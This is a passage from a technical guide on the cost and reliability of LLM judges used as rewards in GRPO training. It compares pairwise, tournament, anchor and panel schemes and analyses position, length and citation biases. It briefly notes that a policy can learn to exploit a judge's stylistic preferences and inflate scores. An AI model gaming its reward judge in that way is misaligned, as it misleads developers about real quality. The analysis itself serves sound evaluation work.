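- **GPU-hours by role**, with separate figures for generation, updates and judging. These should include every hour for which the run reserved a GPU, even if the GPU was idle. Wan and colleagues preferred to compare judges by tokens, since GPU time also reflects how well each system handles parallel requests. A developer who logs both can divide one by the other, and a low number of tokens per GPU-hour points to poor scheduling.
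- **Policy idle time**, above all the time between the end of the last rollout and the arrival of the last reward. If it is close to zero, a faster judge won't shorten the run. The log should also record the slowest call in each batch, because the average can look fine while one long verdict holds up the update.
- **Failed and retried calls.** A retry can use up tokens twice, and a failure can distort the reward. If the judge returns a verdict for only one of a pair's two orders and the training code accepts it, that comparison has position bias again, even though the developer has paid for order swapping.

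## Choosing how many comparisons each group needs

A group of eight rollouts contains 28 pairs. If three judges compare each pair in both orders, skipping a pair saves six calls. Researchers have published several ways to rank a group with fewer comparisons, or with judgements that can be reused for later groups.

The simplest option is a pointwise judge, which needs only eight calls and has no position bias. But it often gives rollouts from one policy nearly the same score. In *ArenaRL*, Zhang, Chen and colleagues (2026) scored an example group repeatedly and found that a rollout's score varied between attempts about as much as scores differed between rollouts. GRPO then magnifies these random differences. A ranking spreads the rewards apart without a numerical scale, but it does so even when the answers are equally good and the ranking is random.

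### All pairs

*RRC* offers two ways to build rewards from a judge's rankings. In the first, the judge compares every pair of rollouts, and a rollout's reward is its number of wins. *RRC* describes the number of calls as growing in proportion to G log G, but its formula, G(G − 1)/2, is quadratic.

The judge's verdicts can contradict one another. It may prefer A to B, B to C, and C to A. *RRC* settles the pairs with the clearest majority of votes first and discards any later verdict that would close such a loop. This takes no extra judge calls. Without this step, the score on the chat benchmark AlpacaEval 2 fell by 0.6 points with a small judge and 1.9 with a larger one.

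Each rollout is compared with seven others, so one verdict flipped by position bias changes only one of its seven results. Slot assignment still matters, because if the training code always shows the lower-numbered rollout first, rollout 1 comes first in all seven of its comparisons and rollout 8 in none. *RRC* avoids this by assigning slots at random. Random assignment doesn't remove length bias, since a padded answer has the same unfair advantage over all seven opponents.

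### Knockout tournaments

A knockout among eight rollouts takes seven matches: four in the opening round, two semi-finals and a final. *Tournament-GRPO* (Yang, Chen and colleagues, 2026) gives a rollout one point for each match it wins. A single tournament produces a coarse ranking, because the winner gets 3 points, the other finalist 2, the losing semi-finalists 1 each, and the remaining four rollouts 0. Repeating the tournament with a new random draw breaks some of these ties. Three tournaments take 21 calls, a quarter fewer than the 28 needed to compare every pair.

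Tournaments save compute by judging some rollouts less often, and half the rollouts in each tournament have only one match. If the judge picks the worse answer 20% of the time, the best rollout wins all three of its matches only 51% of the time (0.8³), and one wrong verdict in the opening round gives it the same rank as the worst. Over three tournaments, a rollout that loses its first match each time gets three comparisons, while comparing all pairs would give it seven.

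A random draw can also make the two best rollouts meet early, which eliminates one of them. Zhang and colleagues reduce this risk by seeding the draw, in these steps:

1. The policy writes one of the eight answers by always choosing the most likely next token. This answer serves as a temporary anchor.
2. The judge compares the other seven rollouts with the anchor, and the scores give a provisional ranking.
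3. The draw pairs the highest-ranked rollout with the lowest, and so on, and a seven-match knockout follows.
4. Average scores from all matches break ties between rollouts that lost in the same round.

This makes 14 matches. The judge sees each match in both orders, for a total of 28 calls, the same as judging all pairs in one order. Zhang and colleagues used the all-pairs ranking as their standard and report that the seeded tournament nearly matched it. The choice between the two therefore depends on how much it helps to judge each match in both orders.

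Tournaments also take longer than you would expect from their number of judge calls. The judge can compare all 28 pairs at the same time, but a semi-final can't start until the opening-round matches that decide its contestants have finished.

### Fixed anchors and sampled references

The other option in *RRC* is to compare each rollout with a fixed set of anchor responses and count its wins. With n anchors, a group of eight rollouts takes 8 × n calls, which is fewer than the 28 needed for all pairs only if there are three anchors or fewer. The main experiments in *RRC* used eight anchors, which means 64 calls per group. Anchors save calls in large groups because the number of pairs grows much faster than the number of anchor comparisons. With 32 rollouts, eight anchors take 256 calls, compared with 496 for all pairs.

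Fixed anchors give every rollout the same opponents throughout training. *RRC* argues for taking them from a frozen model, because anchors from the current policy would improve along with it, and a rollout of the same quality could then get a lower reward later in training. This matters less in GRPO, where the advantages don't change if the rewards of all eight rollouts fall by the same amount.

Fixed anchors also have drawbacks. Once every rollout in a group beats every anchor, all the rewards are equal and the policy learns nothing from that group. If the anchors are in plain prose and the judge prefers markdown, a rollout with markdown has an advantage over all of them each time the prompt comes up. Position bias does less harm if the anchor always occupies the same slot, because it then helps or hurts all eight rollouts alike, although it can still turn close verdicts into identical ones.

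*Writing-Zero* (Jia, Yang and colleagues, 2025) avoids stored anchors by picking one rollout at random from each group as the reference. For a group of eight, comparing the other rollouts with it takes seven calls. Each of those rollouts gets an advantage of +1 if it beats the reference and −1 otherwise. The number of calls therefore grows linearly with the group size, as it does for a pointwise judge (*Open Rubric System*, 2026).

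Comparing every rollout with a single reference makes the reward very coarse. If the reference is the third-best rollout, the two above it both get +1, and the fourth-best gets the same −1 as the worst. The reference's quirks also affect the whole group. If the reference is padded and the judge favours length, better but shorter rollouts get −1. *IRPM* (Song, Xie et al., 2026) notes that the possible loss from this approximation has not been explicitly quantified. It instead trains a pointwise judge on pairwise preferences.

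### A stored quality scale

*RankBuffer* (2026) combines anchors with direct comparison. For each prompt, the software keeps a list of earlier answers ordered from worst to best, and uses it to rank a new group:

1. The judge reads the whole list and one new rollout, and returns the rollout's place in the list. This takes eight calls, which can run at the same time.
2. If two or more rollouts land in the same gap between anchors, the judge ranks them in one further call.
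3. The software turns the complete ranking into evenly spaced rewards from −1 to +1.
4. It then updates the list. A rollout that lands beyond either end can become a new anchor, as can the middle rollout of any gap that holds three or more. An anchor inside the list is removed if no rollout lands next to it during three passes through the prompts.

Four anchors create five gaps, so eight rollouts take between 9 and 12 calls. The published run averaged about 9.2. Skipping the extra ranking in step 2 cut the calls by 16% but lowered the average benchmark score from 57.27 to 54.34.

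This scheme carries old errors forward. The prompt presents the anchors as already in order, so the judge doesn't check them again. The anchor added at the top is the rollout the judge rated highest, which it may have overrated. If length bias puts a padded answer there, later, more concise answers have to beat it to rank above it. The software never removes the anchors at the two ends. Because the judge places one answer in a list, there is no pair of answers to swap. A developer could ask again with the list reversed, but this would double the calls, and *RankBuffer* does not test it.

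The evidence for updating the list is mixed. When the list started with answers from Nectar, a public dataset of ranked responses, freezing it after one pass lowered the average score from 57.27 to 55.01. Freezing a list that started with the policy's own rollouts raised the score from 55.34 to 56.54.

The method also depends on repeating prompts. The experiment went through 1,000 prompts four times. In a run that uses each prompt only once, the judge would have no list built from earlier rollouts, so the developer would need ranked answers to every prompt from another source.

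### How the counts grow

The table shows the judge calls per group for one judge and one vote. Every scheme except the seeded tournament uses a single order.

| Scheme | Formula | G = 8 | G = 16 | G = 32 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pointwise | G | 8 | 16 | 32 |
| One sampled reference | G − 1 | 7 | 15 | 31 |
| Stored scale with four anchors | G + gaps with several rollouts | 9–12 | 17–21 | 33–37 |
| Three knockouts | 3(G − 1) | 21 | 45 | 93 |
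| Seeded tournament, both orders | 4(G − 1) | 28 | 60 | 124 |
| All pairs | G(G − 1)/2 | 28 | 120 | 496 |
| Seven fixed anchors | 7G | 56 | 112 | 224 |

With eight rollouts, comparing all pairs takes about a third more comparisons than running three knockouts, and a developer might accept the difference to give every rollout seven comparisons. With 32 rollouts, it takes more than five times as many.

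### Tokens and calls in the same training run

*RankBuffer* tested most of these schemes with the same policy (Qwen3-8B) and the same judge (Qwen3-30B-A3B-Instruct). Each run had 200 steps, with 20 prompts per step and eight rollouts per prompt, for a total of 32,000 rollouts. The score is the average across four benchmarks for open-ended writing and chat. "RRC-SCR" is the all-pairs version of RRC.

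| Method | Judge tokens | Judge calls | Tokens per call | Average score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GRPO with pointwise scores | 25.0M | 31,374 | 800 | 53.06 |
| Tournament-GRPO, three knockouts | 157.3M | 84,000 | 1,870 | 56.82 |
| ArenaRL, both orders | 154.9M | 101,388 | 1,530 | 57.47 |
| RRC-SCR | 200.8M | 104,028 | 1,930 | 57.71 |
| RankBuffer | 88.8M | 36,861 | 2,410 | 57.27 |

RankBuffer makes only 1.2 times as many calls as pointwise scoring but uses 3.5 times as many tokens, because the judge reads the list of anchors again for every rollout. It still uses less than half the tokens of RRC-SCR and scores almost as well.

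The judge determines which of the two ratios matters. In this experiment, the RankBuffer judge returned only a position or an order, so nearly all its tokens were input. If every call also produced 1,000 tokens of reasoning, the number of calls would matter more. At the Claude Sonnet 5.5 prices used earlier, counting all the recorded tokens as input, the judging would cost about $364 for pointwise scoring, $546 for RankBuffer (1.5 times as much) and $1,442 for RRC-SCR.

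Caching also narrows the gap in input tokens between RankBuffer and pointwise scoring. The RankBuffer prompt places the new rollout last, so all eight placement calls for a group begin with the same text. With four anchors and the text lengths of the running example, the server would process 32,800 input tokens for these calls without a cache and 9,000 with one. Pointwise scoring of the same group takes 10,400 without a cache and 6,200 with one.

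ArenaRL uses more compute in the table than it needs to, because it is the only method here that judged everything in both orders. With one order, it would use about 77 million tokens, which is fewer than RankBuffer, but it would still make more calls than RankBuffer. Its score might also change.

The token total for the fixed-anchor version of RRC in the full results is probably a misprint. It is listed as 200,817,235, the same as for RRC-SCR, even though the fixed-anchor version made 218,914 calls, more than twice as many. The total fits RRC-SCR, because another all-pairs method in the comparison used 188 million tokens for about 103,000 calls, so the true total for the fixed-anchor version is likely higher.

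The scores call for caution because the same model judged the rollouts in training and graded all four benchmarks. A policy that learned to exploit this judge's preference for some style would score higher on the benchmarks too. The differences between the best methods are also small. Two all-pairs methods that made the same comparisons, and differed mainly in how they turned wins into rewards, scored 57.71 and 56.38. The gap between RankBuffer and RRC-SCR was a third of that.

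Fixed anchors averaged 51.61 in this comparison, worse than pointwise scoring, but in *RRC*'s experiments they did slightly better than comparing all pairs. *RankBuffer* used seven Nectar answers per prompt as anchors, while *RRC* generated its own with a reference model. The policy's answers had probably become better than the Nectar answers. By the end of the RankBuffer run, 82% of the anchors in the top tenth of the quality scale were rollouts that had ranked above everything already in the list.

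### Whether more comparisons improve the policy

Yang and colleagues trained a 7-billion-parameter policy to write research reports and varied the number of knockouts per group. These are the Deep Research Bench scores after one pass through the training prompts. The pointwise row averages five methods, some of which score each grading criterion in a separate call.

| Method | Calls per group | Hours of training | Score |
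|---|---|---|---|
| Pointwise | 8 or more | 11.5 | 39.0 |
| One knockout | 7 | 59.7 | 42.4 |
| Two knockouts | 14 | 62.9 | 51.0 |
| Three knockouts | 21 | 67.8 | 52.3 |
| Four knockouts | 28 | 73.1 | 46.3 |
| All pairs | 28 | 88.6 | 46.3 |

Three knockouts took 67.8 hours, 23.5% less than the 88.6 hours for all pairs, and produced a better policy. But the number of calls explains only a small part of the running time. One knockout needs fewer calls than pointwise scoring but took five times as long, while each additional knockout added only three to five hours. Some of the extra time over pointwise scoring may come from waiting for each round to finish before starting the next, and from reading two long reports in each match. The rollouts may also have grown longer in the tournament runs.

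More knockouts didn't reliably raise the score. After a second pass, the score of the policy trained with four knockouts had risen from 46.3 to 55.0, while the score of the one trained with three had fallen from 52.3 to 47.8. Each result comes from a single training run, so a developer can't conclude that any one count is best.

The advantage over pointwise scoring is better supported, because Yang and colleagues also had a different model grade the policies after the first pass. The tournament-trained policies scored 38.6 to 43.1, compared with 35.5 for all pairs and at most 33.5 for pointwise scoring. The gaps were much smaller on a set of medical questions, where the tournament policies scored 51.1 to 52.5, all pairs 51.7, and the best pointwise method 50.6.

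Comparison methods might do better just because they use the judge more. *RRC* tested this by giving a simpler method, which compares each rollout with one reference answer, the same number of judge queries. The simpler method used the extra queries to repeat the same comparison and took a vote. It scored 32.8% on AlpacaEval 2, while all pairs scored 36.4% and fixed anchors 35.8%. When it averaged the judge's probabilities instead of counting votes, it scored only 30.1%. GPT-5, which had not supplied the training rewards, did the final grading. On mathematics problems the differences were small, with 45.2% for the simpler method and 45.6% and 46.4% for the other two. At least for open-ended chat, comparing a rollout with a new opponent seems to help more than repeating an old comparison.

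In *RRC*, too, running time was a poor guide to the number of calls. With the larger judge, training took 13.2 hours with all pairs and 10.6 hours with fixed anchors, even though the anchors required more than twice as many calls. Using eight votes per comparison added only 1.2 hours to the anchor run and 2.0 hours to the all-pairs run. Many of the extra calls did not lengthen the run because eight copies of the judge ran in parallel and overlapped with the policy's updates.

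### Testing a scheme before training

A developer can compare several of these schemes by judging every pair in a sample of groups, in both orders. For 100 groups of eight rollouts, this takes 5,600 calls, or about $78 at the running example's prices. These verdicts cover every match that a knockout or a sampled reference could require, so the developer can replay these schemes many times without further judge calls and count how often each one ranks the rollouts as the full comparison does. Fixed anchors and stored scales need some new calls, because the sample contains no verdicts on stored answers.

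The sample should include rollouts from late in a trial run, when the answers in a group are likely to be closer in quality and bias can determine more of the verdicts. A scheme that passes this test reproduces the judge's full ranking with less compute, but it also reproduces any preference the judge has for long or heavily formatted answers.

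## Deciding whether to pay for both orders and for a panel

Once a developer has chosen which rollouts to compare, judging each comparison in both orders, adding judges and repeating votes each multiply the cost. In the running example, the second order doubles the bill from $49,000 to $98,000 per million rollouts, and a panel of three then triples it. Whether the extra calls are worthwhile depends on which errors the judge makes, because each kind of call reduces only some of them.

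### The parts of a judge's error

Suppose a judge compares rollouts A and B, and its verdict is a number that is positive when it favours A. The number is a sum of five parts:

verdict = d ± b + c + u + e

- d is the true difference in quality.
- b is the order effect. It counts as +b when A comes first and −b when A comes second, so b is negative for a judge that favours the second slot.
- c is the error that all the available judges share, such as a common preference for markdown.
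- u is the error particular to one judge, such as a liking for its own phrasing.
- e is random noise, which changes each time the same judge answers the same question.

Averaging the two orders gives d + c + u + (e₁ + e₂)/2. This cancels the order effect and reduces the noise, but leaves c and u unchanged.

| Remedy | Order effect b | Shared error c | Judge's own error u | Noise e |
|---|---|---|---|---|
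| Both orders | Cancels | Unchanged | Unchanged | Variance halves |
| One call in random order | Cancels on average, adds variance b² | Unchanged | Unchanged | Unchanged |
| Panel of m judges | Shrinks only if the judges favour different slots | Unchanged | Variance falls to 1/m | Variance falls to 1/m |
| n votes from one judge in one order | Unchanged | Unchanged | Unchanged | Variance falls to 1/n |

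The shared-error column shows no reduction for any option. Soumik measured how swapping the order affects style bias, which is largely a shared error, and the bias score changed by no more than 0.06 in either direction.

### Both orders or a random one

Suppose a judge has an order effect of b = 0.5 and noise with a variance of 1. If it compares every pair in a group of eight once, each rollout takes part in seven comparisons. With a random order, each call adds b² = 0.25 to the variance, so the average of seven calls has a variance of 1.25/7, or 0.179. Splitting the calls four and three between the two orders cancels the order effect in all but one of them and reduces the variance to 0.148. With no order effect, it would be 1/7, or 0.143.

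These figures favour swapping only if the number of opponents doesn't matter. With 28 calls per group, the judge can compare all 28 pairs once, or 14 pairs in both orders. Using both orders leaves each rollout compared with only three or four of its seven opponents, so its reward depends partly on whether they happened to be strong or weak. If the reward is the average verdict and rollout quality has standard deviation τ, this adds about τ²/7 to the reward's variance. Judging every pair once in random order instead adds b²/7, where b is the order effect. So at an equal number of calls, judging fewer pairs in both orders is better only when b is larger than τ. A ranking method that allows for the strength of each opponent would reduce the variance caused by having fewer opponents.

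A developer can avoid most of this trade-off by planning the order of each comparison instead of leaving it to chance:

1. Arrange the eight rollouts in a circle.
2. Show each rollout first against the next three around the circle, and second against the previous three.
3. Toss a coin for the four pairs that sit opposite each other.

Every rollout then comes first in three or four of its seven comparisons, so the order effect cancels in all but one. The variance is again 0.148, this time with all seven opponents and no additional calls.

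With this schedule in place, nearly all of the improvement from judging each pair in both orders comes from averaging out more noise, and little comes from correcting position bias. Judging all 28 pairs in both orders reduces the variance to 0.071, while judging them twice in the planned order reduces it to 0.077. Either option takes 56 calls.

Planning the order cancels b only if the order effect is about the same for every opponent, while swapping also cancels an effect that differs from pair to pair. This difference is likely to matter when some rollouts have headings or citations and others don't. It also matters in a knockout, where a rollout may have only one match and can't rely on later ones to even out the order. This is a good reason for ArenaRL's choice to judge every match twice.

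### How large order effects are now

The smallest estimates of position bias come from Soumik's test with identical answers, in which the five judges scored at most 0.04, well below their scores for style bias. He ran the test on 50 pairs in the spring of 2025.

His results on 400 pairs of different answers from MT-Bench contain a harder test. When he swapped the order and turned every disagreement into a tie, the share of ties rose for all five judges:

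| Judge | Ties, one order | Ties, both orders | Wins lost by the answer listed first | Wins lost by the answer listed second |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 3% | 14% | 34 | 8 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 4% | 13% | 28 | 6 |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 24% | 33% | 22 | 11 |
| GPT-4o | 4% | 21% | 48 | 30 |
| Llama 3.3-70B | 4% | 17% | 30 | 23 |

If the disagreements were purely random, the two answers should have lost wins at similar rates. The answer listed first lost about twice as many in total, so all five judges probably favor the first slot. The lean is small, since the difference between the last two columns is 2% to 7% of the 400 pairs, well below the style bias of every judge except GPT-4o.

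Newer evidence confirms that tests with identical answers can miss order effects. In *Debiasing as a Measurement Intervention*, Zhao, Wang and Chen (2026) gave Claude Sonnet 4.6 and DeepSeek V4-Flash identical plain answers in both orders, and every verdict was a tie. Order effects appeared when the answers had the same content but one also displayed citations. The order effect in these judges therefore depended on the pair, and a planned schedule handles that case least well.

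Small specialised judges can be much more sensitive to the order of the answers. In *Alternating Reinforcement Learning for Rubric-Based Reward Modeling in Non-Verifiable LLM Post-Training*, Xu, Liu and colleagues (2026) tested five judges with 7 or 8 billion parameters on six sets of answer pairs, running each set in its original order, in reverse order and shuffled. On one set of instruction-following pairs, the accuracy of one judge, RRM-7B, was 29.6% in one order and 75.8% in the other.

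That figure is an extreme case. Averaged over the six sets, RRM-7B swung by 22 points and the other four judges by 1.3 to 6.2 points. Rubric-ARM, which Xu and colleagues built and trained on shuffled pairs, had the smallest swing, at 1.3 points. Some of that swing may be random, because Rubric-ARM's output is sampled.

When the order of the answers was shuffled, RRM-7B's accuracy was 51.0%, close to the 50% expected from random guessing. Shuffling removed the advantage of the favoured slot, but it couldn't help the judge tell the answers apart.

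General-purpose judges from different companies also vary widely in how much order affects their verdicts. *BayesJudge* (Zhang, Meng and colleagues, 2026) had three models compare summaries in both orders and used a statistical model to estimate each judge's order effect, β. The estimates were −0.11 for DeepSeek-V4-Flash, −0.57 for GPT-4o-mini and −2.35 for Claude Haiku 4.5. All three are negative, which means these judges favour the second slot, unlike the five in Soumik's study. Claude Haiku 4.5 gave order-dependent verdicts on 908 pairs. It chose whichever summary was shown second on 794 of them, and whichever was shown first on one.

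The judges in this experiment had to answer with a single letter, without any reasoning, so the estimates may not carry over to a judge that writes an analysis first. They do show that the size and even the direction of the order effect depend on the model, the prompt and the kind of answer, so a developer can't rely on a general figure for "current judges".

### When the verdict is only a win or a loss

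The sum at the start of this section treats a verdict as a number on a continuous scale. Most judges return only "A", "B" or "tie", and then the order effect no longer cancels cleanly. The model in *BayesJudge* makes the problem visible. Leaving ties aside, the log-odds that the judge chooses A (the logarithm of the probability of A divided by the probability of B) are:

- 2(θ + β) when A comes first
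- 2(θ − β) when A comes second

θ is the strength of the preference for A, apart from A's position. Adding the two lines gives 4θ, so β cancels exactly on this scale. It doesn't cancel in win rates, because a probability must stay between 0% and 100%. The table applies the three estimates to a pair where A is moderately better (θ = 0.5). The last column assumes the random parts of the two verdicts are independent.

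| Judge | β | A wins when first | A wins when second | Average | Orders disagree |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| No order effect | 0 | 73% | 73% | 73% | 39% |
| DeepSeek-V4-Flash | −0.11 | 69% | 77% | 73% | 40% |
| GPT-4o-mini | −0.57 | 47% | 89% | 68% | 53% |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | −2.35 | 2% | 99.7% | 51% | 97% |

Swapping the order of the answers keeps Claude Haiku 4.5 from favouring either one, but it also removes almost all of the difference between them, with the better rollout winning 51% of the time instead of 73%. The verdict is fair but contains hardly any information, so a developer with such a judge would do better to change the judge or the prompt than to run both orders. For a judge like DeepSeek-V4-Flash, the second order makes almost no difference. Swapping is most useful for judges between these extremes, where the order effect is large enough to matter but doesn't hide the judge's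 preference.

In the first row, even a judge with no order effect contradicts itself on 39% of such pairs because its verdicts are noisy, so a disagreement doesn't necessarily indicate position bias.

#### What happens to the disagreements

The value of judging the second order also depends on how the training code handles conflicting verdicts. Xu and colleagues trained policies in two ways and handled conflicts differently in each. For direct preference optimization (DPO), which trains on pairs of preferred and rejected answers, they discarded every pair whose verdict changed with the order. A discarded pair takes as much compute to judge as any other but contributes nothing to the update.

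In their GRPO runs, they compared each of six rollouts with a reference answer that the policy wrote by always choosing its most likely next token. The reward was the average of the two orders:

- 1 if the rollout won both times
- ½ if the orders disagreed
- 0 if it lost both times

A disagreement is useful here because ½ ranks a rollout below a clear winner and above a clear loser. It becomes useless when every rollout in the group gets ½, since all the advantages are then zero. At the disagreement rates in the table, that would happen in about 2% of groups of six for a judge like GPT-4o-mini and in about 85% for one like Claude Haiku 4.5. In many of the remaining groups, one rollout would get 1 and the other five would get ½. GRPO would then give the rollout that got 1 an advantage of +2.24 based on a single unusual verdict.

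Policies trained this way with Rubric-ARM averaged 55.4 on a set of benchmarks, compared with 52.3 for policies trained with another judge, RM-R1, and 46.8 before training. The result doesn't show how much the second order contributed, because every Rubric-ARM reward used both orders and the ablations cover only the judge's training schedule and format reward. The second order may have mattered less than usual here, because the judge compared all six rollouts with the same reference answer, and keeping that answer in a fixed slot would already have limited the harm from position bias.

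The treatment of ties also explains why swapping seems to help on one benchmark and hurt on another. In Soumik's experiments, swapping raised agreement with human verdicts on MT-Bench by 0.7 to 4.7 percentage points. It lowered agreement by 1.5 to 11.1 points on LLMBar, where one answer is clearly better but the other is superficially appealing. People had called 24% of the MT-Bench pairs ties, so some of the ties that swapping added were correct. LLMBar has no ties, so each disagreement between the two orders counted as a full error. If a disagreement counted as half a correct verdict, as it does in the GRPO reward above, the swapped score would equal the average of the two single-order scores. The LLMBar result is therefore not evidence that swapping damages a reward that gives half credit.

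A better prompt can reduce disagreements before any averaging. When Soumik ran Claude Sonnet 4 on MT-Bench in both orders, 33% of the results were ties with a minimal prompt, and 12% were ties when the prompt also asked for step-by-step reasoning and scores on five criteria. Agreement with the human verdicts rose from 58.8% to 69.5%, and both versions took two calls.

#### Ties from the prompt itself

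Instructions against bias can also produce ties, even when the judge is called only once. Zhao and colleagues wrote 100 pairs of answers that reached the same correct conclusion. One answer in each pair gave a complete chain of evidence, while the other left out a step but displayed citations. Two annotators agreed that the complete answer was better in 91 of the pairs. The judges then compared the answers under five increasingly strict prompts.

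| Judge | Complete answer wins, plain prompt | Complete answer wins, second-strictest prompt | Ties, second-strictest prompt |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.5 | 100% | 99% | 1% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 100% | 71.5% | 28.5% |
| DeepSeek V4-Flash | 99.5% | 79% | 21% |

Under the second-strictest prompt, the judge had to ignore citations, length and polish, but could still prefer the answer with more complete support. Even so, two of the three judges stopped distinguishing many of the pairs. Under the strictest prompt, GPT-5.5 called 98% of pairs ties, which is less surprising because that prompt required a tie whenever the final answers matched.

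Zhao and colleagues only evaluated judges and trained no policies. In training, a tie of this kind would keep a real difference in quality from affecting the update. Zhao and colleagues distinguish it from two harmless kinds of tie: those between answers with the same content, and those on borderline pairs where human readers also see no clear winner. A developer who counts ties without checking a sample by hand can't tell whether an instruction has removed a bias or made the judge less able to detect differences in quality.

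### What a panel removes

A panel averages the errors that differ between its members. Suppose every judge's error has variance σ², and the errors of any two judges have correlation ρ, which is 0 if they are unrelated and 1 if they are identical. The average of m judges contains m separate variances and m(m − 1) covariances, each equal to ρσ²:

variance = [mσ² + m(m − 1)ρσ²] / m² = σ²(ρ + (1 − ρ)/m)

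The second term shrinks as the panel grows, but the first doesn't depend on m. The table shows the share of a single judge's variance that remains.

| Judges | ρ = 0.2 | ρ = 0.5 | ρ = 0.8 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 100% | 100% | 100% |
| 2 | 60% | 75% | 90% |
| 3 | 47% | 67% | 87% |
| 5 | 36% | 60% | 84% |
| 9 | 29% | 56% | 82% |
| No limit | 20% | 50% | 80% |

With ρ = 0.5, a panel of three uses three times the compute of one judge and leaves 67% of a single judge's variance. Adding six more judges removes only another 11 percentage points. The title of Kohli's *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes* describes a similar case. If an effective vote means the information from one independent judge, nine judges provide two effective votes when ρ is about 0.44.

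#### Errors that judges share

Judges from three companies can make the same mistake, as Zhao and colleagues found in their citation experiments. They added source labels and evidence blocks to 200 answers to questions from HotpotQA, a question-answering dataset, without changing the content. With an ordinary prompt, GPT-5.5 preferred the version with citations in 85.8% of comparisons, Claude Sonnet 4.6 in 50.9% and DeepSeek V4-Flash in 47.2%. Nearly all the other verdicts were ties, and none of the three judges chose the plain version in more than 0.3% of cases.

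A panel of these judges could weaken the preference by adding ties but could not outvote it, because almost none of their verdicts go against it. A larger panel would help only if it included judges without the preference.

During training, shared errors probably do more harm than the formula suggests. The formula treats errors as random from one comparison to the next, but if every panel member overrates answers with source labels, the policy will write more such answers, and the panel's error will grow in one direction. Using the panel's lowest score instead of its average would stop the policy from exploiting a single lenient judge, but it wouldn't help against a preference all the judges share.

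Correlation is also harder to measure than noise. Two judges that agree may both be right or both be wrong, so a developer can't calculate ρ from their rate of agreement. The developer needs human verdicts on some of the pairs to find each judge's errors and calculate the correlation between the two judges' errors.

#### Weak members and order effects

Adding a judge can make the panel worse. Suppose the current judge's errors have a standard deviation of 1, a second judge's have a standard deviation of k, and the correlation between their errors, ρ, is 0.5. The variance of their simple average is (1 + k + k²)/4, which is below 1 only if k is less than about 1.3. The panel therefore has a larger error than the first judge alone if the second judge's typical error is more than about 30% larger than the first's. Extra judges that take little compute to run can easily exceed this limit. Weighting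 the better judge more heavily solves the problem, but estimating the weights also requires human verdicts.

A panel is also not a reliable substitute for judging both orders. Zhang and colleagues estimate negative order effects for all three of their judges, with an average of −1.01, so combining the judges does not cancel the effects, although the paper suggests that it does. A panel of these models that always saw the same rollout first would favour the second slot more strongly than GPT-4o-mini does alone.

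Showing some panel members the pair in one order and the rest the pair in the other order reduces the order effect without extra calls. The effect cancels completely only if the members are equally biased towards the same slot. If Claude Haiku 4.5 saw one order and DeepSeek-V4-Flash the other, an imbalance of more than 1 would remain on the *BayesJudge* scale, nearly all of it due to Haiku.

There is little evidence for using panels as a source of rewards. Verga's group tested juries on finished answers, so no policy could adapt to the jury's preferences. The earlier work that Soumik reviews has mixed results. One study found wider panels fairer, but in another, by Ma and colleagues (2025), several interacting judge agents amplified some biases.

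#### Repeated votes from one judge

Asking one judge several times works like using a panel whose members differ only in their random errors. Xu and colleagues took a majority vote of five runs of Rubric-ARM, and its average accuracy on ten tests rose from 74.8% to 76.2%. Accuracy rose by 4.3 points on a test of precise instruction-following but fell by 0.1 points on a test of chat answers. The older judge Rubric-RM, which started lower, gained 2.9 points on average from the same fivefold increase in calls.

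A small gain from voting can mean that the judge has little noise to remove, or that its remaining errors are the same in every run. In both cases, more votes are not worth the compute. A judge that always picks its most likely next token has almost no noise, so repeated votes would return nearly the same verdict each time.

### Spending a fixed number of calls

To compare the remedies, suppose the shared error has a variance of 0.5, the judge's own error 0.25 and the noise 0.25. Apart from order effects, the errors of any two judges then have a correlation of 0.5. Suppose also that all judges have the same order effect, b = 0.5. The table shows the error variance of a single comparison.

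| Calls | How the developer spends them | Shared | Own | Noise | Order | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | One judge, random order | 0.50 | 0.25 | 0.25 | 0.25 | 1.25 |
| 2 | One judge, same order twice | 0.50 | 0.25 | 0.13 | 0.25 | 1.13 |
| 2 | One judge, both orders | 0.50 | 0.25 | 0.13 | 0 | 0.88 |
| 2 | Two judges, opposite orders | 0.50 | 0.13 | 0.13 | 0 | 0.75 |
| 6 | One judge, three votes in each order | 0.50 | 0.25 | 0.04 | 0 | 0.79 |
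| 6 | Three judges, both orders | 0.50 | 0.08 | 0.04 | 0 | 0.63 |

Two calls to different judges give slightly lower variance than six calls to the same judge. Using three judges and both orders gives the lowest variance, but the four extra calls reduce it only from 0.75 to 0.63. Of that 0.63, 0.50 is shared error that more calls cannot remove.

These sizes are assumptions, and a developer should replace them with measurements. The sample of 100 groups described earlier, with every pair judged in both orders, already provides most of the data. If the disagreements between orders favour one slot, they show the order effect. Repeating a few hundred of the calls in the same order measures the noise. Running a second judge once on the 2,800 pairs costs about $39 at the running example's prices, and a few hundred human verdicts would help separate the judges' shared errors from the rest.

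With those numbers, the calls for a group of eight can be spent in this order:

1. **The first 28 calls** go to comparing every pair once, with the planned order that puts each rollout first in about half its comparisons. If the budget is smaller than that and the scheme is a knockout, both orders come before additional tournaments when the order effect is large.
2. **Before buying more calls**, replace the judge or change its prompt if most pairs go to the same slot in both orders. Averaging would leave too little of the judge's preference to train on.
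3. **The next 28 calls** go to a second judge that sees each pair in the opposite order, provided that its typical error is no more than about 1.3 times the first judge's and its order effect is similar. If no such judge is available, the first judge sees the pairs again in the opposite order. A repeat in the same order is never the better choice on accuracy, though caching can make it somewhat cheaper.
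4. **A third judge** is worth its price only if the measured correlation is low. At ρ = 0.5 it reduces the remaining variance from 75% to 67% and raises the judging bill by half.

If the shared error is the largest part, as it is in the table, changing the judge's input is a better use of the budget. Zhao and colleagues tested a method that uses two calls per comparison. The first rewrites both answers as a list of facts, reasoning steps and missing support, without the citations, and the second compares the lists. On the 100 pairs with an incomplete answer, the three commercial judges chose the complete one 97% to 100% of the time. On pairs with the same content, every verdict was a tie.

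The method used about four times as many tokens as an ordinary call and cost 5.3 to 5.9 times as much. The first call may also do part of the judging, since it has to note which support is missing. In a training run, the developer could rewrite each rollout once and use the result in all seven of its comparisons, which would add eight calls to the group instead of 28. Zhao and colleagues did not test this version. It would suit tasks where the facts matter more than the prose, but not a task like writing a letter of condolence, where a list of facts would leave out most of what the judge is supposed to assess.

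## Deciding how long the judge should reason

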